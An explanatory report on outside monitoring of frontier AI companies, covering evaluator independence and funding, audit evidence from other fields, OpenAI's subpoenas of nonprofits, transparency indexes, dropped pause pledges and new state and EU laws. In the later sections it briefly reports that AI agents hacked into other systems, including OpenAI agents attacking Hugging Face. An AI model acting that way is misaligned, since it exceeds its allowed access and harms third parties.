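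Governments also promote the AI industry. In 2025 the British department that houses the AI Security Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to expand the use of AI in public services. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. The following month, the UN's telecommunications agency and its partners launched a commission that brings together heads of state and technology executives, including Jack Clark, who co-wrote the 2021 proposal for governments to monitor AI companies. None of this proves that officials have suppressed a finding, but a minister who has just announced a data centre with a company will not be eager to publish evidence that the company is careless.

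National rivalry also encourages governments to be lenient with domestic companies and harsh on foreign ones. In autumn 2025 the US centre published an evaluation that found models from China's DeepSeek far more likely than American models to obey malicious instructions. The Commerce Department presented the results as evidence of American dominance. The tests may well have been sound, but a government that publishes harsh findings about foreign developers and keeps quiet about domestic ones gives readers a distorted comparison.

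### Monitoring Chinese developers

Chinese developers have some duties at home that many Western developers don't. In its December 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute found that binding rules on labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents gave Chinese firms stronger baseline accountability on some indicators. Companies that offer chatbots to the public must also register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which publishes the names of registered services but not their safety assessments.

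Chinese officials may therefore know a good deal about developers' conduct, but outsiders see little of it. Experts at a July 2026 meeting organised by Tanner and colleagues said that the International AI Safety Report's main risk categories appear in Chinese AI law and shape how China tracks risks. They disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before seeing evidence of human-level AI. The meeting's rules kept speakers anonymous, so readers can't judge what each speaker's claims were based on.

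Commitment trackers have even less to work with, because none of the twelve companies on METR's list is Chinese. The products are easier to study, because Chinese companies have released many of their best models with open weights, which foreign researchers can download and test without permission. Concordia AI, an organisation in Beijing, also tests Chinese and foreign models for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

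Access to the models could shrink, though. Participants at the July meeting had noticed Chinese developers moving towards staged releases under commercial pressure. If those developers stop publishing the weights of their best models, foreign testers will have to test them through services that the companies control and can withdraw.

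## Can the monitors stay independent?

Chinese developers could cut off foreign testers by withholding their weights. American developers can already end METR's access at will, and METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with them affected some of its decisions about what to publish. Money and career prospects can also influence a monitor. At worst, this leads to capture, in which a monitor comes to serve the interests of those it oversees.

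### How monitors lose their independence

An auditor who relies on fees from the company it audits has a reason to please it, even if nobody offers a bribe, because the company can hire someone else next year. When companies choose their auditors, lenient ones win more work, so the whole market can become more lenient.

Research institutes can have a similar problem. Epoch AI's *Our funding* explains that the institute relies mostly on grants and donations but also receives funding and contracts from outside organisations, including AI companies such as Google. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics test for AI models, but Epoch did not disclose this until December 2024. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's funding.

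A company that controls access can influence a monitor without threatening it, because the monitor can guess what would annoy the company. METR first tested GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements that gave it no right to tell outsiders what it found, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. METR's terms have since improved a great deal, but a reader of its report on four companies commented that "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

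Donors can influence a monitor without asking for anything. If one foundation provides most of the budget, staff will have its priorities in mind when they choose what to study. Donors also decide which groups can afford to exist, so a whole field may come to share its funders' views.

Finally, a researcher who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to offend it. METR competes directly with AI companies for staff, as its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*. People who leave a developer to join a monitor bring inside knowledge, which monitors need, but also friendships and sometimes shares in the company. Barnes and AVERI's co-founder, Miles Brundage, both used to work at OpenAI.

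### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, which they report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat's courts had required highly polluting plants to commission a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and send pollution readings to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the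 readings.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A control group of 240 carried on as before. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
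- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also back-checked a sample of control plants without warning the auditors. Under the old system, auditors had reported that 93% of the control plants met the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, and put 73% of them just below it, but the back-checks found 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

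Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly when the plant had not hired them, so the improvement came from different incentives and not simply from better auditors. Auditors still reported far more dust readings just below the limit than the back-checks found, which shows that some false reporting continued.

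Plants in the treatment group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's. The fall came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished plants. It warned of closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

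The result for emissions is less secure than the result for honesty. A few control plants had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimated effect, though the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine. They also couldn't separate the effects of the four changes, but auditors started reporting noticeably more pollution when accuracy pay began, which suggests it helped. They tentatively put the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

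### What could carry over to AI audits

Central payment would be the easiest part of the experiment to copy. Developers could pay a levy to an independent body, which would set and pay the auditor's fee. METR already goes further by taking no money from AI companies. But the plants also lost their choice of auditor, whereas an AI developer can still invite METR, choose a friendlier evaluator or have no outside evaluation.

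Random assignment would be harder because few organisations have the skills and an evaluator may need weeks to understand how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work such as financial auditing. An independent body could therefore choose an evaluator from an approved list and assign it to a developer for several years, provided the developer could object only on narrow grounds, such as a conflict of interest.

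For back-checks, a second team could repeat a random sample of the first team's tests or reread some of the same records of agents' reasoning. The developer would have to keep the old version of the model available. This would catch careless work. The colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants in the same way as the auditors, so a large gap between their readings was good evidence that someone was wrong. AI evaluators lack that advantage, because two competent teams could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model might cause a catastrophe.

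Paying auditors for accuracy has the same limitation. It could reward an auditor for correctly reporting whether a developer ran the tests it had promised, but there is no independent measure of catastrophic risk to check the auditor's overall verdict against.

### Credit rating agencies

Companies that issue bonds pay the largest rating agencies to judge how likely they are to repay. The US commission that investigated the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had given its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Honest mistakes about house prices explain part of that, but research also points to how agencies are paid. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

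Job offers can also compromise a monitor's independence. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found that analysts gave inflated ratings to companies that later hired them.

The agencies' valuable reputations did not prevent the problem. AI auditors may find it even easier to be lenient without anyone noticing. A bad bond rating becomes obvious when the borrower defaults, but a developer with poor safeguards can go years without a disaster.

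### Who funds the watchdogs and evaluators?

The four bodies below depend on donations, but they draw the line between themselves and developers in different places.

| Body | Money | Links with developers | What else it wants or needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVERI | $7.5 million raised by its launch in January 2026 | Free use of models and gifts from AI companies' employees, but no cash from frontier developers | Audits for every frontier developer |
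| METR | Many donors and a small contract with the EU's AI Office | Free use of models, but no money from AI companies or frontier developers' employees | Continued access |
| Midas Project | Less than $75,000 in 2024 | Denies any funding from Elon Musk | Public pressure on developers |
| Future of Life Institute | Largely a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency | A co-founder was an early investor in Anthropic | Stricter regulation |

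AVERI hoped to raise $13 million, enough to pay 14 staff for two years, according to AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, a summary of a Fortune article. One of its donors, the AI Underwriting Company, insures AI systems and could benefit if audits became common. AVERI has a rule against taking money from AI developers, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026).

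That rule doesn't cover employees, whose wealth may be largely in company shares. The Decoder quotes Brundage as saying that such donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. This is plausible, but readers can't easily tell a worried employee from one who wants auditors to go easy on their employer. AVERI mainly studies and promotes auditing, so the conflict is less serious than it would be for an organisation that judged companies.

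METR refuses gifts made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. It publishes a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the UK AI Security Institute and individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic, so the ban on employees' money doesn't exclude everyone with an interest in a developer's success. METR also accepts large amounts of free computing from AI companies for its tests. Paying the companies it evaluates for that computing would be expensive, and METR would still depend just as much on their permission.

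The Future of Life Institute has a more obvious conflict of interest. It grades companies while campaigning for laws that would restrict them, and its index gives companies credit for endorsing one of the institute's causes. Outside experts assign the grades, which limits the staff's influence, but the institute chooses the experts, the indicators and much of the evidence. Readers who disagree with its politics can still use the evidence, but the overall grade is harder to separate from the institute's views about what a responsible company should do.

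### Shared donors and shared assumptions

Critics argue that these groups are less separate than they look. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary complained that organisations opposing its restructuring would not say who was "really funding them", and asked whether their backers held shares in its competitors. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* also quotes Leading the Future, a super PAC that OpenAI's president helps fund, as describing a "vast force" trying to slow down AI. Gyges makes a more specific complaint about METR's closeness to Anthropic.

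The best-documented ties between AI watchdogs and a rival of OpenAI are to Anthropic, although OpenAI was looking for links between its critics and Musk. Coefficient Giving has funded AVERI, and Coefficient's main donor was an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, Coefficient's former head, now works at Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He is also the main funder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and METR has received money on the fund's recommendation.

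These ties do not seem to have made the monitors lenient with Anthropic. METR has called Anthropic's risk report inadequate for ruling out misalignment, and the Midas Project has publicised the company's abandoned promise to pause. Anthropic ranks first in the Future of Life Institute's index, but Wang and colleagues, using different methods, also ranked it near the top, second of 16.

The charge that donors and staff share the same assumptions is harder to answer. Many of them came to AI out of fear that it could cause a catastrophe. They may agree too readily about which dangers deserve attention, and pay too little to workers' rights or the concentration of economic power. The AI Now Institute, which has refused all corporate donations since mid-2022, focuses on such issues, so its work is a useful check.

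The groups reject the idea that someone else directs them. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said the group wanted OpenAI's mission to succeed and that any other suggestion was "false and a distraction". METR argues in *Why donate?* that a wide range of independent donors keeps its work trustworthy. Having many donors protects METR if one threatens to withdraw support, but it offers less protection against the influence of a worldview that many of them share. Support from foundations with little history in AI safety, such as Pew and Packard, does more to reduce that influence.

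### OpenAI's subpoenas

Companies can also put legal pressure on the groups that watch them. In August 2025, OpenAI sent separate subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to the Midas Project and its founder, Tyler Johnston. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, an article in The Verge (Field, 2025), reports that at least seven nonprofits, including Encode, the San Francisco Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, had revealed by 20 October that OpenAI had subpoenaed them.

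OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its defence against a lawsuit by Musk, who was trying to stop its conversion to a for-profit structure. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, published the nine requests made to Encode, and Mowshowitz reproduced them in *OpenAI #15*. Several asked about Musk's possible role in founding or funding the group. Others sought the name of every funder, with dates and amounts, and all documents about OpenAI's governance and about SB 53, which California's legislature was still debating.

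OpenAI asked the Midas Project for all its funding sources and its documents about the restructuring. Johnston said this amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about it. *The OpenAI Files* had relied partly on confidential conversations with former staff, so handing over the documents could have revealed those people's identities to the company they had criticised.

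Kwon called the subpoenas a routine part of litigation. He said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He also said that lawyers normally begin with broad requests and negotiate them down, and that OpenAI had commented on SB 53 but had not opposed it.

It was reasonable to ask Encode whether Musk had paid for its brief. Groups that demand openness from companies weaken their case when they keep their own donors secret, although some donors may fear retaliation. But the request about SB 53 covered every document on the bill, whether or not Musk was involved. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field it was "really hard" to see how the requests were relevant to the lawsuit.

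OpenAI's suspicions about Musk also rested on weak evidence. It thought one group might be connected to him because the group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The owners explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street. Kwon called the Midas Project "suddenly newly formed", and Johnston replied that it was 19 months old, according to Futurism. That means it was founded around the time Musk first sued OpenAI, in February 2024, but Johnston said he had never spoken to Musk or taken his money.

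The subpoenas seem to have produced little. Encode refused to hand over private communications, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said OpenAI never replied to the objection. Johnston also avoided producing everything OpenAI requested. In late August a magistrate judge blocked further requests about Musk's offer to buy OpenAI and any involvement by Meta (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). Kwon later said that the period for gathering evidence had closed and that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered.

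Some OpenAI staff objected to the subpoenas. Joshua Achiam, the company's head of mission alignment, wrote that it should avoid becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He accepted that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but compared the risk to public trust with that posed by the earlier dispute over its exit agreements.

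Fighting a subpoena is expensive even for a group that never hands over a document. Encode had three employees, and Calvin estimated that free legal help saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project had only Johnston, and when he tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, every insurer he approached turned him down. At least one explicitly gave the dispute between OpenAI and Musk as the reason. The Midas Project carried on, and in February 2026 it accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53.

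## Does monitoring change what AI companies do?

The Midas Project survived OpenAI's subpoenas, but a watchdog can be independent and persistent without affecting the companies it watches. Crediting monitors with a change requires knowing what the company would have done without monitoring.

### Why cause is hard to establish

AI companies change their practices for many reasons, including new laws, rivals' products, customers' demands and their own research. Several of these often push in the same direction. For example, Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy between July 2025 and June 2026. During that period, the Future of Life Institute was grading companies on such policies, and SB 53, which requires large developers to have an internal reporting channel, came into force. Either could explain Anthropic's decision, and so could something else.

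Companies can also raise their scores without improving the conduct those scores are meant to measure. A company that publishes a whistleblowing policy will do better on a scorecard even if its managers still punish people who speak up. In workplace safety, researchers can check for this by counting injuries. Nobody can count the catastrophes that AI companies narrowly avoided, so most research on AI monitoring covers only what companies publish or how their products perform on a test.

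A convincing study would compare companies that monitors watched with similar companies that they ignored. That is nearly impossible for frontier developers, because there are so few and the same monitors watch almost all of them.

### The Gender Shades audit

AI's closest equivalent to such a comparison is from 2018 and concerns much simpler products. That February, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit of commercial software that classifies people's gender from photographs. They named three suppliers, IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, whose software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

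In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested software from the three companies named in the first audit, using the same photographs of members of parliament. By the retest in August 2018, all three had released new versions, each within seven months of the first audit. Error rates had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women, and by between 5.7 and 8.3 points overall. Raji and Buolamwini also tested software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, and found that it misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women respectively.

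An important gap in the study is that nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these photographs before, so they might have been improving too, from an even worse starting point. The named companies might also have acted without any publicity, and learning about the fault may have mattered to them as much as the embarrassment. The researchers had sent them the results before publishing, and IBM said when the audit came out that it would release a much more accurate version that month.

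Even so, the audit probably deserves much of the credit. Errors fell most in the group that Buolamwini and Gebru had drawn attention to, although that group also had the most room for improvement. The companies could fix the problem without giving up a product or delaying one for years. In *Actionable Auditing Revisited*, Raji and Buolamwini (2023) wrote that it was still difficult to turn audits into corporate accountability.

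### Three editions of a transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers several frontier developers and has the longest record of any AI company scorecard. Developers get one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose, such as how much computing power they used to train their main model. The average score rose sharply in 2024 and fell almost as sharply in 2025.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
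|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who gathered the evidence | The researchers | The developers | Seven developers; the researchers for the other six |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 55 new, 36 adapted, 9 unchanged |

Researchers changed the Foundation Model Transparency Index's method for both the 2024 and 2025 editions, so its results do not by themselves show that companies became more open and then less open. In 2023, the researchers searched for information that was already public. In 2024, they asked companies to fill in reports, which could include previously unpublished information. Each company that appeared in both of those editions disclosed some new information, on an average of 16.6 indicators, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues,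 2025).

That is good evidence that the index had an effect, because the companies released the information in reports they wrote for it. Not all of it was very revealing. For example, several companies earned points by clarifying that they had not used human labour to create training data. Taking part was voluntary, and five of the 19 developers the researchers approached did not submit a report, so the 2024 average leaves out some companies that may have had more to hide. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) is suitably cautious in concluding that the index improves transparency in combination with other interventions.

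The fall in 2025 is even harder to interpret because the indicators had been revised. The original plan, set out in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), was to update them as the industry changed, and the new ones were often stricter. A company could previously earn a point for a vague statement that its model was capable of "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

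The group of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined the index in 2025, and all four scored below the average. The nine companies in both editions averaged about 55 points in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of six points, compared with 17 for all companies. Changes among the nine varied widely, from a gain of 31 points for IBM to losses of 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral.

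Some of the decline occurred because companies disclosed less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Only seven of the 23 companies the researchers contacted in 2025 agreed to submit reports, half as many as the year before. One that declined said its team was too busy. Companies that disclose information mainly because a researcher has asked for it may stop when they lose interest in the exercise.

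The 2025 edition also has a more encouraging example. When Wang and colleagues scored the White House commitments, 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they protected model weights. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their protections, and Wan and colleagues say that some did so because of the index. The two studies covered different companies and used different criteria, so the improvement is smaller than it looks. A description also can't show whether the weights have become harder to steal.

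Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses, came first, second and third. Business customers may ask more questions before they buy, in which case the index would partly measure pressure from customers.

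There is much less evidence that the AI Safety Index changes what companies do. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. He said more than half of the companies had answered the latest survey, after little interest at first. But his institute runs the index, and a company can answer a survey without changing anything else.

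### Press releases about workplace safety

The best-designed study of publicity comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began sending local media and trade publications press releases about employers it had fined at least $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020).

The cutoff created something close to an experiment. Employers fined just above $40,000 had probably behaved much like those fined just below it, but OSHA issued press releases only about the first group. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this to study how publicity about one workplace affected others, particularly nearby ones in the same industry. After a press release, these other workplaces complied substantially better with safety rules and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as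 much as a single press release did.

This is stronger evidence than the Gender Shades comparison because employers had little control over which side of the cutoff they fell on. The fall in injuries also shows that employers did more than improve their paperwork. Since employers below the cutoff had paid fines too, Johnson could separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the fines.

AI watchdogs shouldn't expect results on this scale. OSHA publicised violations that its own inspectors had found, and neighbouring employers knew those inspectors could visit them too. When the Midas Project accuses a company of breaking its safety framework, the company can dispute the accusation and carry on.

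Johnson also found evidence that employers improved safety to avoid costly reactions from their workers, who were the people at risk. The American Economic Association suggested in a summary of the study that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could reduce the effect. AI researchers rarely have a union, but they have unusual bargaining power because rival companies want to hire them. However, many own shares in their employer, and an unsafe model would mostly harm people who don't work there.

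A similar effect may have occurred between AI companies in July 2026. That month, OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic searched its own test records for break-ins. OpenAI's trouble gave Anthropic an obvious reason to check, although Anthropic might have done so without the publicity.

### Pause pledges

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models became too dangerous, according to the Future of Life Institute. They did this while watchdogs were saving copies of their policies and journalists were writing about the changes. The institute's reviewers thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

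Scrutiny was evidently not enough to make the companies keep these promises. A pause could cost a developer billions of dollars in revenue while its competitors carried on, which is much worse than a few days of bad press. *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, from the San Francisco nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes how looser commitments can let developers move faster, which gives every developer more reason to loosen its own.

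Monitoring may have contributed to companies' retreat from strict promises. Such promises expose a company to accusations from watchdogs and to legal trouble under SB 53, so its safest response is to promise less. No one has shown that this was the main reason for the changes, and the companies themselves emphasise competition.

Without monitoring, the companies might have dropped the pledges sooner or without telling anyone. Anthropic may have been open about its change partly because it knew outsiders would compare the two versions. If so, monitoring made the company more open about the change but did not prevent it.

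The institute advises each company on how to improve its score "with relatively modest effort". Its advice to Anthropic under that heading includes restoring the pause commitment, which would take a great deal of effort. Companies are more likely to adopt some of the other suggestions, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, and their grades could then rise even though the most demanding promise is still missing.

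### The statement before Anthropic's share sale

Investors have more leverage over a developer than most readers of a scorecard do, because the developer needs their money. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology figures published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff.

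The Center for AI Safety organised the statement. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the centre's three main charges: that Anthropic was presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage while warning of its dangers, that it had dropped its commitments to pause, and that it had lobbied to weaken safety bills. The dropped commitments are a matter of record. The charge about lobbying leaves out the favourable letter Anthropic eventually wrote about SB 1047.

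The signatories included Judea Pearl, a Turing Award winner, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants companies to build AI as fast as possible. Several others monitor AI companies, including Tegmark, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, and David Krueger, one of the seven experts who graded companies for the AI Safety Index. Four months earlier, that index had ranked Anthropic first. The two judgments are compatible, because a company can be safer than its rivals and still fall far short of what the reviewers think is necessary.

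An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company wanted to show it could "build AI carefully and succeed commercially", so that companies would compete on safety. This is a rival theory of why AI companies change, in which the example of a successful competitor matters more than outside critics. What happened to the pause pledges fits this theory poorly, since the leading companies all moved in the wrong direction on them.

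Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, 17% above the sale price, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). More than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters that day. We can't tell from the share price whether investors had heard the protesters' warning or cared about it.

Companies usually sell new shares for less than the market will pay, so a rise on the first day is normal. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026), by Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, lists average first-day rises for US offerings since 1980. Anthropic's rise looks low or high depending on which of these averages it is compared with.

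| Group of US share offerings | Average first-day rise |
|---|---|
| All, 1980–2025 | 19.0% |
| Technology companies, 1980–2025 | 31.2% |
| Offerings priced above the range first proposed, 1980–2025 | 50% |
| Companies with annual sales of at least $500 million, 2001–2025 | 13.3% |

Anthropic belongs in all four groups. It first proposed a price between $70 and $78 and set the final price on 18 November, according to The Munich Eye's *Anthropic Closes Up 17% on Debut After Record $81.3 Billion IPO*. The statement came out the same day. If the statement worried the large investors bidding for shares, it could have lowered the offer price, and the first-day rise would not show this.

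Researchers normally measure the effect of news by comparing the change in a company's share price when the news comes out with the change in similar companies' prices. They couldn't do that here because Anthropic's shares were not yet publicly traded. Other events could also have affected the price. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that US share indexes were at seven-month lows, and *Anthropic IPO breaks record as shares surge 17%* (Condon and Ortutay, 2026) mentions that Nvidia's chief executive had recently been forced out. A fall in Anthropic's shares would therefore have been just as hard to attribute to the statement.

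The choice of day also affects whether investors appear to have ignored the statement. Nolan reports that Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and had slipped closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. Someone could argue from the first day that investors ignored the statement, or from the later fall that they did not.

The statement also contained little that investors didn't already know. Anthropic had announced the end of its pause commitment nine months earlier, and its prospectus warned of existential risks. A share price reflects the profits investors expect. An investor could fully agree with the statement and still buy the shares, because most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. Investors have a financial reason to respond to safety criticism when they think it will lead to lost customers, fines or restrictions on sales.

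### When monitoring seems to work

The cases where AI companies changed course under pressure share some features, but the cases are few, and successes are easier to notice than failures.

Monitoring works better when it names the company. Gender Shades named IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, so none of them could assume that readers would blame someone else. By contrast, METR's report on four developers avoided inviting comparisons between them, so no single company had to answer for the worst safeguards. Johnson's study suggests that naming one company can also influence others, if they think they could be named next.

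The company also needs to be able to fix the problem without giving up much. OpenAI took no more than a week in 2024 to drop its threat to cancel former employees' shares, and it lost little by doing so. Companies have published policies and corrected software under similar pressure. The pause pledges were specific promises by named companies, and monitors documented the changes well, but keeping the promises would have required the companies to give up too much.

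A claim is harder to dismiss if anyone can check it. A company can hardly dispute an error rate of 31% on a fixed set of photographs, or a number in a model card that exceeds the company's own limit. But Anthropic can indefinitely dispute that it is "not a safe AI company", because there is no agreed definition of a safe one. The statement also didn't ask for any particular change, so even a sympathetic executive would not have known how to satisfy its signatories.

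Finally, someone with power over the company has to care about the finding. The employers Johnson studied worried about their workers, and OpenAI needed to keep its staff's trust. Anthropic's new shareholders could sell their shares but could not outvote the founders.

These conditions favour small changes. A watchdog that uses them to choose its campaigns may win often without getting companies to adopt the most expensive safety measures, since a company will rarely accept a large cost that its competitors can avoid.

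## How does outside monitoring relate to formal regulation?

A law can impose the same burden on every competitor at once, which publicity rarely does. Once such a law exists, the usefulness of outside monitors depends on what the law allows them to do. There are four main possibilities.

| Relation | What the monitor does | What the state must provide | Closest example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute for rules | Holds companies to their voluntary promises | Nothing | White House accord |
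| Fire alarm | Reports suspected breaches to an authority | Rules, and an authority that responds | The Midas Project's allegations under SB 53 |
| Third party in enforcement | Sees the regulator's evidence, joins negotiations and can sue | Legal rights for the monitor | Four nonprofits' lawsuit against AI developers |
| Licensed private regulator | Develops detailed standards and checks companies against them | Required outcomes, licences and supervision | California's independent verification organisations |

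### Promises in place of rules

The United States has no federal law on frontier AI safety. The government's main response to the break-ins of summer 2026 was another set of promises, in a one-page accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September after a meeting with President Trump.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord's four points together call for controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, staff with enough authority to stop models hacking into other systems, assessment by outsiders, and an independent board committee that reviews reports on the controls.

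The White House announced no penalty or enforcer. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but left out the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can act against companies that mislead consumers about their practices, so it would have been the natural agency to pursue a signatory that broke its word.

Outsiders can check some of the promises. For example, they can find out whether a company has an independent board committee and who sits on it. The promise of outside assessment is harder to check because its requirements, as Duball describes them, are broad. A company might claim to meet them with a short review of one model or with a team of evaluators working in its offices. Six METR staff started work inside Anthropic about two weeks after the accord, but Anthropic had made that commitment separately.

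Voluntary promises can delay legislation or prepare the way for it. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord refers only vaguely to future laws. Dario Amodei called the accord "a start", whereas Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Developers' promises can lead to law, as they did in California. When legislators passed SB 53 in 2025, they noted that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. The act turned these promises into legal duties, whereas before, outsiders could only complain if a developer broke them.

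### Who checks compliance with the new laws?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework on ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its use of outside evaluators and the risks of using its models internally. With each new model, it must publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under the framework and their results. It must not make seriously misleading statements about its compliance, although honest and reasonable mistakes are exempt.

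The company largely decides what goes in its framework. It has to describe how it sets thresholds, but the act doesn't specify what they should be. The company can also weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 assigns no one to routinely check that developers follow their frameworks. The state's Office of Emergency Services collects incident reports and confidential summaries of internal risks. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill would have allowed $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

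New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies much of SB 53 but creates a stronger supervisor. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and require additional reports. Large developers must tell the office who owns them and share its running costs, so its funding doesn't depend on pleasing any one company. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

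Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York legislators also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

The EU's AI Act gives officials more power. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to write a safety framework, send it to the AI Office and, with some exceptions, use independent evaluators. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the act still applies to the company.

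Since August 2026 the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

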